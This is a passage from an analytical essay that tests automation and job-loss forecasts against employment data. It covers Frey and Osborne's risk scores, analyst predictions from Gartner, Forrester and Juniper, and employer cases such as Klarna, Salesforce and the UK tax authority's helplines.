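Coelli and Borland also criticised individual labels. The workshop marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their official task list includes interviewing staff and advising managers. Coelli and Borland objected that interpreting financial information was usually thought to be beyond AI. That part of the objection is weaker now that language models routinely interpret documents, but it is still hard to see how the workshop could have been confident about this in 2013. Coelli and Borland also found that jobs needing more manual dexterity got higher risk scores, although dexterity was supposed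 to be an obstacle to automation.

The threshold made a larger difference. Using employment figures that leave out the self-employed, Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of workers at high risk:

| Score needed to count as high risk | Share of workers at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% |
| 0.7 (Frey and Osborne's choice) | 48.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% |

The method gives no reason to prefer one cutoff over another. Customer service representatives would have counted as high risk at a cutoff of 0.5, but they did not at 0.7.

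Arntz and colleagues later put only 9 percent of US jobs at high risk, using a survey of what individual workers do. They argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, some of which are hard to automate. This is sensible, but the lower number is probably due mainly to their choice of model. In *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) asked 35 Austrian experts about the 100 most common occupations in Austria, ran different models on the answers, and found that most of the gap between high and low estimates came from the model used.

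Suppose 60 percent of experts think machines could do a certain job. If a model requires yes-or-no labels, researchers may record the majority view as "yes", and jobs that closely resemble this one will score near 1. If the model allows fractions, they can record 0.6, and those jobs will score near 0.6, below a high-risk threshold of 0.7. The first model therefore puts far more jobs at high risk, even though the experts' opinions are the same.

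### What the estimate committed its makers to

In the 2017 version of their paper, Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They were estimating what technology could replace, over an unspecified number of years. On that reading, their 47 percent estimate cannot be tested, even with a count of jobs in 2033.

But Coelli and Borland point out that Frey and Osborne sometimes went further. In the same paper, Frey and Osborne gave a period of "perhaps a decade or two" and wrote that high-scoring occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". This implies a testable prediction that jobs with high scores should, on average, do worse than jobs with low scores. High-scoring jobs need not disappear, because growing demand could outweigh automation, but the scores should help to predict which jobs grow and which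 shrink.

### Testing the scores against employment

For the service jobs with published scores, Frey and Osborne's ranking largely matched later changes in employment. Employment of telemarketers and tellers, who had higher scores, has fallen steeply, while customer service representatives, who had a middling score, still held more jobs in 2025 than in 2008. However, telemarketing was already shrinking fast when Frey and Osborne wrote, so a forecast that simply extended past trends would also have ranked it near the bottom for job growth.

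The scores performed much worse across all occupations. Coelli and Borland compared them with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran a similar test using its own risk scores. Georgieff and Milanez tracked employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*

| Test | Growth in high-risk jobs | Growth in the comparison group |
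|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland, United States, 2013–18 | +7.4% | +10.9% (all other jobs) |
| Georgieff and Milanez, 21 countries, 2012–19 | +6% | +18% (low-risk jobs) |

In both tests, high-risk jobs grew, but more slowly than lower-risk jobs. The gap looks wider in the OECD test partly because that test leaves out medium-risk jobs. Georgieff and Milanez also found that employment growth after 2012 was no weaker, and if anything stronger, in countries that had more high-risk jobs that year. The scores were therefore somewhat useful for predicting which jobs would do relatively badly, but the results did not support the idea that countries with many high-risk jobs would run short of work.

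Coelli and Borland then tested whether the Frey and Osborne score added anything to what economists already knew. On its own, a score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less job growth over the five years, and the score explained only 2.4 percent of the variation between occupations. They then added a classification, in use since 2003, that sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or cognitive. The effect of the score shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The older classification still mattered, with routine cognitive jobs (office and sales work) growing by about 1 percent and the other three groups by 11 or 12 percent.

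This result is the most damaging for Frey and Osborne, who had claimed that existing frameworks were inadequate for the newer technologies. About 81 percent of workers in routine cognitive jobs were in occupations they scored as high risk. They correctly predicted that office and sales work would do badly, but an economist could have predicted that ten years earlier without their classifier. However, the test covered only five years, while their claim was about two decades, and it ended before language models were in use.

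*Oops*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, extended the test to the end of 2021. It found a correlation of 0.26 between a higher risk score and weaker employment, which means the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9 percent. The weak correlation is a fair criticism of Frey and Osborne's ranking, but ITIF presented the result as the failure of a forecast that 47 percent of jobs would disappear, which Frey and Osborne had not made.

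For the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel examined 27 occupations that writers on automation had named as examples of jobs under threat. Combined employment in these occupations grew 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than US employment as a whole. Handel did not deny that technology had destroyed jobs, but saw little sign of a general acceleration in job losses or a break with earlier trends. Handel argued that writers who used single occupations as illustrations had ignored growing demand, the variety of work within one job title, and employers' habit of giving workers new tasks when machines take over old ones.

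### Newer exposure scores

Language models prompted a new set of scores. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could halve the time a person needed for it without loss of quality. They estimated that about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. Their definition of exposure is looser than Frey and Osborne's because it includes tasks that people would still do, but faster. A high score could mean fewer jobs, or the same number of people serving more customers.

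The tests so far disagree, partly because they cover different people. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025), Frank, Ahn and Moro compared several exposure scores using US unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020, before ChatGPT was released. No single score predicted which occupations would have more unemployment, but a combination of them did. This suggests that each score captured a different part of what makes a job vulnerable, which is a reason not to rely on any one ranking of exposed jobs.

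Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Customer service representatives were one of the main examples. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, which makes it less likely that the decline occurred because exposed firms were doing badly. It can't fully rule out other causes, such as companies having hired too many young staff during the pandemic.

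In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots did no better or worse on either measure than those who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Denmark's labour market differs from that of the US, and the records cover only about two years after ChatGPT's release. Studying workers who used chatbots and kept their jobs is also a poor way to learn what happened to people whom companies never hired.

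In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff, the Anthropic economist who tested the old careers guides, and Peter McCrory tried to account for the gap between what models can do and what people use them for by giving more weight to tasks for which people were already using Anthropic's Claude at work. Customer service representatives again ranked near the top. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed jobs since late 2022, but they found tentative signs that employers had slowed hiring of young people into those jobs. This is more consistent with the US payroll study than it first appears, because a company that stops replacing agents who leave will have fewer young workers without making anyone unemployed. A test that counts only unemployed former agents will miss that change.

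## Predictions by industry analysts and vendors

Frey and Osborne declined to estimate how many jobs machines would take. Industry analysts, who sell companies research and advice about technology, are much more willing to give a number and a date. Gartner and Forrester in the United States and Juniper Research in Britain have all published forecasts about customer service. Most are about adoption, but some are about jobs or money. Vendors, who sell the technology, repeat these forecasts in their marketing, often with changes.

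### The 85 percent claim

In a blog post, Digital Leadership Associates (2018) quoted a 2011 Gartner prediction that by 2020 customers would "manage 85% of their relationships with the enterprise without interacting with a human". The wording apparently comes from a brochure for a Gartner event. Robb (2011) reported in *Social CRM Dominates Gartner 360 CRM Conference* that social media dominated Gartner's conference on customer relationships that spring. The prediction may therefore have been about websites and online communities rather than machines that talk.

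Later versions of the 2011 prediction referred specifically to AI. Vonage, which sells business phone systems, wrote in *Eight Stats About AI in Customer Service and What They Mean* that "AI bots will power 85% of customer service interactions by 2020". The trade publications CX Today and Call Centre Helper printed the same sentence, also crediting Gartner. Paying a bill on a website would have counted towards the 2011 prediction but not towards this version.

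Even the original wording can be judged in opposite ways, depending on which customer contacts are counted. Suppose a bank's customer opens its app 96 times in a year to check a balance or pay someone, and also has four problems. The app solves one and the customer phones about the other three. Of the 100 dealings with the bank, 97 involved no human, so the prediction looks too cautious. If only the four requests for help are counted, it looks badly wrong, because the bank settled just one without a person.

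The prediction had probably come true by 2020 if every use of a website or app counts, though nobody seems to have measured this. It failed if only requests for help count, since Gartner (2019) reported that just 9 percent of customers solved their issues completely through self-service. Even for requests for help, the result depends on whether use or resolution is measured. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers, Gartner (2024) found that 73 percent used self-service at some point, but that it fully resolved only 14 percent of issues.

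### Forecasts of automated contacts

In January 2015, Gartner (2015) made a forecast that was easier to test. It estimated that nearly 60 percent of customer service interactions had needed a human in 2014 and predicted that only a third would by 2017. The 9 percent figure for 2019 is very hard to reconcile with that forecast, and Gartner said at the same time that live call volumes were not falling. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2014 estimate, which implies that about 40 percent of interactions already didn't need a human. Either self-service got much worse in five years or Gartner was counting something different.

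Gartner (2018) predicted that 25 percent of customer service operations would use virtual assistants or chatbots across their channels by 2020, up from under 2 percent in 2017. A year later, Gartner (2019) surveyed 452 service leaders and found that 37 percent were piloting or using these tools. The forecast was right if pilots count, but may not have been otherwise, because many trials never went into regular use. The 2017 figure is also doubtful, since Gartner said in its 2018 announcement that more than half of organisations had already invested in virtual assistants.

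Netimperative, a marketing news site, reported the 2018 forecast as a quarter of service operations being "handled by chatbots", which is a much stronger claim than the original. Gartner separately forecast that AI would entirely handle 15 percent of interactions by 2021, five times the share in 2017, and Capgemini's *Smart marketers are leveraging artificial intelligence to bolster customer experience* repeated that forecast. Radley (2019), in *Five Ways AI is Changing Customer Service*, gave the forecast without the word "entirely", which makes the 15 percent far easier to reach.

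Gartner (2022) estimated in August 2022 that AI was automating 1.6 percent of contact-centre interactions. That is about a ninth of the 15 percent forecast for 2021, and about half of the 3 percent that the forecast implied for 2017. The two estimates may cover different kinds of contact, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

### Forecasts of money saved

Forecasts of savings are harder to check because nobody tracks savings worldwide. Juniper Research's *Chatbots, a Game Changer for Banking & Healthcare, Saving $8 billion Annually* (2017) forecast that chatbots would save over $8 billion a year by 2022, up from $20 million in 2017. Juniper expected banks and healthcare providers to save about four minutes per enquiry, worth $0.50 to $0.70, according to Fortune (2017). At that rate, saving $8 billion would require chatbots to handle between 11 and 16 billion enquiries a year.

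Gartner's estimate of 17 million contact-centre agents in 2022 allows a rough check of Juniper's total. If each agent handled 10,000 contacts a year, as in the hypothetical call centre at the start, they would have handled 170 billion contacts, and 1.6 percent of that is 2.7 billion. On these assumptions, Juniper's total looks several times too high, though chatbots outside contact centres would add to the 2.7 billion.

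Juniper's starting figures also changed. MacTech (2018) reported that in July 2018 Juniper forecast savings of $11 billion by 2023, up from an estimated $6 billion in 2018. Together, the two forecasts imply that savings grew 300-fold in a single year, presumably because Juniper changed what it was counting.

Juniper also expected over 90 percent of interactions with banks' bots to succeed without a human by 2022, Netimperative reported. Gartner's survey of 497 customers that winter is an imperfect test because it covered all industries, but it found far lower rates. Customers who had used a chatbot resolved 58 percent of returns and cancellations and 17 percent of billing disputes, according to BizTechReports' *Only 8% of Customers Used a Chatbot*.

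The largest figure came from Gartner, which predicted in August 2022 that conversational AI would cut agents' labour costs by $80 billion in 2026 and that one in ten interactions would be automated by then. If automating a tenth of interactions saved a tenth of the labour, saving $80 billion would require an average labour cost of about $47,000 a year per agent, which seems high for a worldwide workforce with many people in lower-wage countries. Partly automating other calls could account for some of the savings. Gartner thought that having a machine take a caller's name, policy number and reason for calling might save up to a third of an agent's time on the call.

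No one has yet measured the total for 2026, but the available surveys don't suggest savings on that scale. Gartner (2026) found that only 24 percent of service and support leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI, and that customers' use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022.

### Forrester's job forecasts

In *Robots Won’t Steal All The Jobs* (2015), Forrester analyst J. P. Gownder predicted that automation would eliminate 16 percent of US jobs by 2025 and create the equivalent of 9 percent, a net loss of 7 percent. Forrester's *Robots, AI Will Replace 7% Of US Jobs By 2025* added that office and administrative staff would be disrupted fastest.

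Forrester forecast a net loss of jobs, but total US employment rose from 161.0 million in 2018 to 170.3 million in 2025, according to BLS projections data. If Forrester was counting only jobs that automation destroys or creates, other job growth could have hidden the loss, and no job count could test the forecast. Forrester correctly predicted that office support would do worse than other work, although that group's share of jobs had been falling since 1980.

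Another Forrester report, in September 2016, became known as a forecast that 6 percent of US jobs would go by 2021. Accounts of the forecast differ in certainty. The Next Web's *Robots will ‘steal’ six percent of US jobs by 2021, report suggests* (2016) quoted the report as predicting that by 2021 "a disruptive tidal wave will begin". Itdaily365's *AI and robotics could replace 6% of U.S. jobs by 2021* (2016) said machines "may have taken up to 6 percent" by then. The Guardian, as Slashdot quoted it, wrote that robots "will have eliminated 6%", starting with customer service representatives. Six percent was over 9 million jobs. The US had about 3 million customer service representatives in 2019 and about 350,000 fewer by 2025.

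In its annual forecast, *Predictions 2019*, Forrester expected 10 percent of jobs to disappear and 3 percent to be created. That meant a net loss of 7 percent in about a year, which had previously been expected to take a decade. US employment grew in 2019. In a survey that year by 451 Research, another analyst firm, only 17 percent of respondents expected automation to reduce their organisation's staff over the following 12 months.

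Forrester's *Predictions 2020* was more modest, forecasting that automation would replace a net 1.06 million office and coordination jobs. Forrester also expected automation to "cannibalize" 3.9 percent of "cubicle" jobs, and two-thirds of contact centres to adopt robotic process automation, software that copies the repetitive steps a clerk takes on a computer. If automation did replace this many jobs, job losses in the pandemic would have hidden the effect.

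Forrester's current forecast, *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, predicts a loss of 6.1 percent, or 10.4 million jobs. Forrester has kept the share at 6 or 7 percent while moving the date from 2021 and 2025 to 2030. AI researchers similarly kept predicting that automated phone banking was five or six years away.

### The forecasts that have come due

| Claim | Made | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
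|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: customers manage 85% of relationships without a human | 2011 | 2020 | 9% of customers fully solved issues by self-service in 2019; other dealings not measured | Unscorable as worded; wrong for requests for help |
| Gartner: only a third of interactions need a human | 2015 | 2017 | Same 9%; live calls not falling | Wrong |
| Forrester: net loss of 7% of US jobs | 2015 | 2025 | Total employment rose | Wrong |
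| Forrester: up to 6% of US jobs gone, customer service first | 2016 | 2021 | Customer service jobs near their peak in 2019; far smaller losses since | Wrong |
| Juniper Research: chatbots save $8bn a year | 2017 | 2022 | No measured total | Unscorable; probably too high |
| Juniper: over 90% of bank bot interactions need no human | 2017 | 2022 | 17% to 58% resolved for three types of issue, all industries | Probably wrong |
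| Gartner: 25% of service operations use virtual assistants | 2018 | 2020 | 37% piloting or using them in 2019 | Right, if pilots count |
| Gartner: AI alone handles 15% of interactions | 2019 or earlier | 2021 | 1.6% in 2022 | Wrong |
| Forrester: 10% of jobs lost, 3% created | 2018 | 2019 | Employment grew | Wrong |
| Forrester: two-thirds of contact centres adopt process automation | 2019 | 2020 | No matching survey | Unscorable |
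| Forrester: net 1.06 million jobs replaced | 2019 | 2020 | Hidden by the pandemic | Unscorable |
| Gartner: $80bn saved in agents' labour | 2022 | 2026 | No measured total; few leaders report returns | Unscorable so far; looks too high |

A forecast would count as "early" if the predicted level was reached after the predicted date, but no survey has yet shown this for any of these forecasts. All the wrong ones overestimated automation or job losses. However, these are prominent forecasts with striking numbers, so they aren't a basis for judging the firms' general accuracy.

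### Autonomous resolution, abandoned cuts and rehiring

In March 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80 percent of common customer service issues without a human, cutting operating costs by 30 percent. Three months later Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. The two forecasts are compatible, because a company can automate common issues and still need people for the rest. Allwork.Space's *AI Set To Replace Millions Of Customer Service Jobs By 2029* (2025) restated the share of issues as a number of jobs, a figure Gartner had not given.

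The 80 percent forecast will be hard to score because much depends on which issues count as "common". In the December 2023 survey, self-service fully resolved only 36 percent of issues that customers called very simple. The technology has since improved a great deal, and by late 2025 a leading model could solve nearly all the tasks in one simulated telecoms support test. Companies and customers have changed more slowly. In early 2026, Gartner found that customers with a service problem were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot. Gartner (2026) reported that 87 percent considered it essential to be able to reach a human.

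The forecast that companies would abandon planned staff cuts rests partly on a poll of 163 service leaders, 95 percent of whom planned to retain human agents. The poll is weak evidence because a company that planned to keep only ten of its hundred agents would be among the 95 percent. Gartner (2025) then predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. This prediction is very likely to hold, because a company would have to remove every agent to contradict it. Gartner said in the same announcement that it expected fewer agents.

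Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. The different titles will make this difficult to confirm from outside the companies.

The best evidence on actual cuts is an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 service leaders. Only 20 percent had reduced the number of agents because of AI, and most said they were serving more customers with steady staffing. Gartner analyst Emily Potosky said of those that had cut, "They're cutting agents to fund AI" (Gartner, 2026). Forrester's analysts similarly report that when clients say their chief executive wants to replace a fifth of the staff with AI, nine out of ten have no mature system ready to do the work.

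These answers don't measure how many jobs were lost. If a fifth of companies, all of average size, each cut a quarter of their agents, total employment would fall by 5 percent, close to the 4.8 percent fall that BLS recorded for customer service representatives in the year to May 2025. The survey also doesn't count people whom companies would once have hired but didn't, and AI has improved quickly since Gartner ran it.

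Gartner has also changed its view of costs. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolved issue by 2030, which is more than many offshore agents cost. It expected the cost to rise as vendors stop subsidising prices and companies give AI harder work. That would still be well below the $8.01 that Gartner reported as the average cost of a live contact in 2019. At that price, AI could save money for a company with domestic staff but might not for one that had already moved the work abroad.

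### Who buys the predictions, and who checks them

Gartner describes its customers as senior executives and "technology providers", so it serves both the buyers and the sellers of service software. It has also sold vendors reprints of its research and jointly branded newsletters to help them "generate leads". The chatbot vendor Yellow.ai offers a Gartner report on a page titled *What Gartner® Says About Agentic AI’s Impact on Customer Service*, which opens with the 80 percent forecast. Forrester's consulting arm writes papers for vendors. The network equipment maker Cisco, for example, commissioned its *Next-Generation Contact Centers Must Become Relationship Platforms* (2011).

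Companies with something to sell have a reason to circulate the most exciting forecasts, though none of this proves that analysts bend their numbers to please vendors. The full reports usually go only to clients, while the public gets a press release with a round number and little about how the analysts reached it. Others then repeat the number without its date or definition. CallSphere's *Contact Center AI* (2026), from another vendor, changed the date of the $80 billion forecast from August 2022 to January 2026 and described it as a measurement of savings already under way. Cautious forecasts are misreported too. ITPro's *‘Digital first, but not digital only’* said in its headline that half of enterprises "are now backtracking" on staff cuts, when Gartner had only predicted that they would by 2027.

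Analysts across the industry rarely revisit their old forecasts, as DevX's *Hey Gartner, Where's Your Dog Food?* complained. Sometimes they issue a larger forecast instead. In 2018 Gartner predicted that 20 percent of brands would abandon their mobile apps by 2019. Gartner (2021), without mentioning that forecast, predicted that 80 percent of customer service organisations would do so by 2025. Gartner also expected internet-connected devices to start 5 percent of service cases by 2018, and Gartner (2023) later expected "machine customers" to account for 20 percent of incoming contacts by 2026.

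Analyst firms occasionally acknowledge their failed forecasts. Gartner had predicted that smart agents would handle 40 percent of mobile interactions by 2020, and one of its analysts admitted to Nicastro, in *A Look Back at Early 2020 Marketing and Customer Experience Predictions*, that this had not happened. Forrester (2022) published a list of its own hits and misses for the year, but it chose which forecasts to include, none of them about customer service, and marked them generously. It counted as a hit its prediction that the standards of GAIA-X, a European cloud project, would "conquer the world", although it reported that no meaningful services had launched on it.

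The usual defence of these predictions is that they are meant to make managers plan, not to be exact. Forrester wrote that its forecasts for 2020 would turn leaders' attention to "adaptability", and has said that clients expect "bold calls". This defence is reasonable when acting on an inexact forecast does little harm. A manager who read in 2018 that a quarter of service departments would soon have chatbots, and began testing one, lost little if the true figure was 15 or 40 percent. But a manager who believed in 2015 that only a third of contacts would need a human by 2017, and staffed for that, would have left many customers waiting.

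Analysts' advice was often sounder than the numerical forecasts it accompanied. Even in 2015, Gartner told most companies to keep "a highly trained core" of service staff. Forrester expected brands to spend $8 billion more on agents in 2020 than in 2019, and wrote that the agent's job would not disappear "anytime soon". In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester told service leaders not to expect a transformation that year, and forecast only that one brand in four would see a 10 percent rise in successful simple self-service.

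## Employers' plans to replace service staff

Unlike analysts, who can only guess what other companies will do, an employer that announces a plan to replace its own staff can cut the jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled or closing an office, even if the machines aren't ready. Judging such a plan therefore requires checking both whether the job numbers matched it and whether the machines took over the work without making the service worse. AT&T's speech recogniser worked well, but the company cut operator jobs later than planned. The UK tax authority later cut staff on schedule, but people kept calling.

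### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets online shoppers pay later. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing as much work as 700 full-time customer service agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's service chats and that an average conversation took two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected its profit to improve by $40 million that year.

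Klarna's service agents worked for outside contractors, so the company had not dismissed 700 employees. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had usually needed 3,000 of these agents and now needed a little more than 2,000. Whether the others kept their jobs depended on the contractors having other clients to serve. According to Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski later said that they did and that "nobody lost their job", but he was talking about other companies' employees.

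Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of the chats, but the company's need for agents fell by less than a quarter. The chats left for people were presumably harder, and agents may also have had calls and emails to answer. A forecaster who assumed that the need for agents would fall by two-thirds would have predicted 2,000 fewer agents, nearly three times Klarna's own figure.

Even the figure of 700 depends on how one converts conversations into numbers of agents. *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. At the old average of 11 minutes each, these would have taken about 420,000 hours, which is a month's work for roughly 2,600 agents working 160 hours each. Agents can hold several chats at once, and some customers might not have bothered to contact a person, so 700 may well be the more sensible number.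 But a company with different assumptions could have announced a much larger number from the same data.

The number of agents whose work the assistant is said to do can also rise without further job cuts. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reported that by November 2025 Klarna put the assistant's work at that of 853 agents, up 22 percent from the start of the year, and its savings at $60 million. Over roughly the same period, Klarna's customers increased by 31 percent, from 87 million to 114 million, so the extra customers' questions could account for the whole rise.

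### Klarna's return to human agents

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organising its customer service, which had led to "lower quality". He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. The change was small at first, although many outlets reported it as a retreat from AI. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) said the pilot had two agents, who logged in from home when they wanted to work. Klarna hoped that such agents would eventually replace the few thousand it still hired through contractors.

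Klarna therefore planned mostly to bring human work in-house, and the assistant kept its share of the work. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* pointed out that this may also save money. Siemiatkowski's complaint about quality was ambiguous too. Klarna had outsourced more of its operations during the same lean years in which it turned to AI, so cheap contractors could have been part of the problem.

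There are signs that Klarna cut too far, though. CX Today's *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* relayed employees' accounts that the company was moving people from marketing, engineering and legal work into customer service. In September 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that "we probably over indexed" on cutting costs with AI, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). By early 2026 Klarna was recruiting agents from among its own customers and presenting human help as a "VIP experience", while the assistant answered the easy questions. Siemiatkowski said that customers were delighted with the new agents, but in 2024 he had also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, so his statements alone don't establish how good the service was.

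### Why Klarna's own workforce shrank

Klarna's own workforce, which included no service agents when the company launched the assistant, also roughly halved. Banking Dive reported the employee numbers for 2022 to 2024 from the company's share-sale filing. The 2025 figure is calculated from the 49 percent fall that Klarna announced in February 2026.

| End of year | Employees | Customer service and operations costs |
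|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | $287 million |
| 2023 | 4,352 | $240 million |
| 2024 | 3,422 | $203 million |
| 2025 | about 2,800 | – |

Klarna launched the assistant in February 2024, but the workforce shrank by 21 percent both in the year before and in the year after. Service costs fell by $47 million in 2023 and by $37 million in 2024, according to Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology. The 2024 drop is close to the $40 million saving Klarna promised but doesn't confirm it, because Klarna measured that saving against its budget, not the previous year's costs, and costs were already falling fast.

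Attrition explains Klarna's employee numbers quite well, since the company stopped recruiting in October 2023 and about a fifth of its staff leave each year. Revenue doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, so the company clearly did more with fewer people. AI may well have helped it manage without new hires, but the headcount doesn't show how much.

Some accounts make the fall in Klarna's headcount look larger by starting earlier. Munis (2026), in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, started from more than 7,000 employees in 2022. That figure apparently includes the roughly 800 people Klarna laid off that year. Siemiatkowski blamed those layoffs on a change in investor sentiment, but Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* reported that Klarna cut the jobs to make way for AI.

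Siemiatkowski has also made two forecasts about Klarna's headcount that we can check. In May 2025 he expected it to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. It was about 2,800 at the end of December, and at a 20 percent annual rate of decline it would have reached about 2,600 by the following May, so he probably overestimated the speed slightly. In February 2026 he forecast fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs. Klarna could meet that target and still do a fair amount of hiring, because if a fifth of the staff left each year and nobody replaced them, 3,000 employees would become 1,920 after two years.

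### Salesforce's support staff

Salesforce, an American company that sells customer-relations software, reported a much larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a 2025 podcast that AI agents had let him reduce support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, reported that the AI agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores.

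If those figures are right, the software took half of the conversations and support jobs fell by 44 percent, a far higher ratio of job losses to automated conversations than Klarna's. That would mean the conversations the software handled had been nearly as much work as those left to people, which is possible but surprising, since companies usually automate the easy ones first. Or some of the jobs may have gone for other reasons. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reported that Benioff talked of "rebalancing" headcount, which could include transfers and unfilled vacancies as well as dismissals.

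Salesforce had about 76,400 employees in January 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*, so losing 4,000 support jobs would shrink the company by 5 percent if it hired nobody elsewhere. Benioff announced the cut after making it, so there was no earlier target to check. In August 2026 Salesforce filed notice of 133 more job cuts, mostly in engineering, without mentioning AI, according to the news site AlgeriaTech.

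### Commonwealth Bank, IBM and BT

Commonwealth Bank of Australia gave up a much smaller plan within weeks. In July 2025 it said that it would make 45 customer service staff redundant because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. In August the bank apologised, conceded that the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff keep them. It had counted the calls that the bot removed but paid too little attention to the calls that staff still had to answer.

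The statements by IBM and BT in May 2023 were longer-term. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that about 26,000 of the company's workers were in roles that did not deal with customers, such as human resources, and that AI and automation could replace 30 percent of them within five years. That would be about 7,800 clerical and administrative jobs by 2028. Two years later, Krishna said that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, while IBM's total employment had risen because it was hiring more programmers and salespeople. IBM would have to replace jobs much faster to reach 7,800 by 2028. However, Krishna had said only that these jobs could be replaced, so his figure is closer to an estimate of jobs at risk than to a commitment.

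BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, said that it would reduce its workforce, including contractors, from 130,000 to between 75,000 and 90,000 by 2030. Philip Jansen, then the chief executive, attributed only about 10,000 of the losses to AI and automation, including some in customer service, although newspapers often mentioned AI in the same headline as the full 55,000. Many of the other jobs would go because BT would finish building its fibre network and need fewer engineers to install and repair lines. BT could reach its total without AI replacing anyone, so anyone checking the forecast in 2030 will need a separate count of the jobs lost to automation.

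### The UK tax authority

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, provides the best evidence of these cases because outside auditors have examined its plans twice. It has been trying for over a decade to move taxpayers from the telephone to digital services and to employ fewer people as a result.

HMRC cut its personal tax staff from 26,000 in 2010–11 to 15,000 in 2014–15. It expected automated phone lines and paperless tax returns to reduce demand for advice. It introduced both in 2013–14, but demand for telephone advice did not fall. Its budget already assumed the savings, so it still cut another 5,600 staff in 2014–15. According to the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, average waits then tripled, and callers with questions about their tax returns waited 47 minutes at the worst point in October 2015.

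HMRC recruited 2,400 people that autumn, and by January waits on the same line had fallen to five minutes. The auditors estimated that callers had lost £4, mostly in the value of their time, for every £1 that HMRC saved on answering them. HMRC's payroll figures alone would not have shown this loss.

The second round began with spending targets agreed in 2021. By then taxpayers were using the digital services heavily: they opened their online accounts and the HMRC app 199 million times in 2022–23, compared with 62 million six years earlier. Yet HMRC still received 38 million calls that year, 3 million more than the year before. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) found that advisers answered 22 percent fewer calls than in 2019–20 but spent 21 percent longer on each. The total time they spent on calls was therefore

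0.78 × 1.21 = 0.94

of what it had been, a saving of only 6 percent. Even that saving came partly from leaving people unanswered. Average waits rose from five minutes in 2018–19 to nearly 23 minutes in 2023–24, when a third of attempts to reach an adviser failed.

The auditors suggested that calls may have become longer because customers were settling simple questions online, advisers had become less efficient, or people who finally got through had saved up several questions. When the auditors tried HMRC's digital assistant, about half of their sample queries still needed an adviser. HMRC estimated that 72 percent of calls resulted from its own mistakes and delays, customers' errors, or people checking on progress. A chatbot that answers tax questions does little to prevent most of those calls.

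HMRC's frontline staff fell by 9 percent between 2019–20 and 2023–24, mostly because another department was taking over tax credits. Staff in personal tax, the largest service directorate, fell by 4 percent. HMRC still started 2024–25 needing to cut its service workforce by 14 percent that year. In March 2024 it announced further restrictions on its helplines, then withdrew the plan a day later after protests. The auditors called its approach "too aggressive" and recommended that it count on staff savings only after it had evidence that new services reduced demand. Hours after their report appeared, the Treasury gave HMRC another £51 million for its helplines (Williams, 2024, *HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines*).

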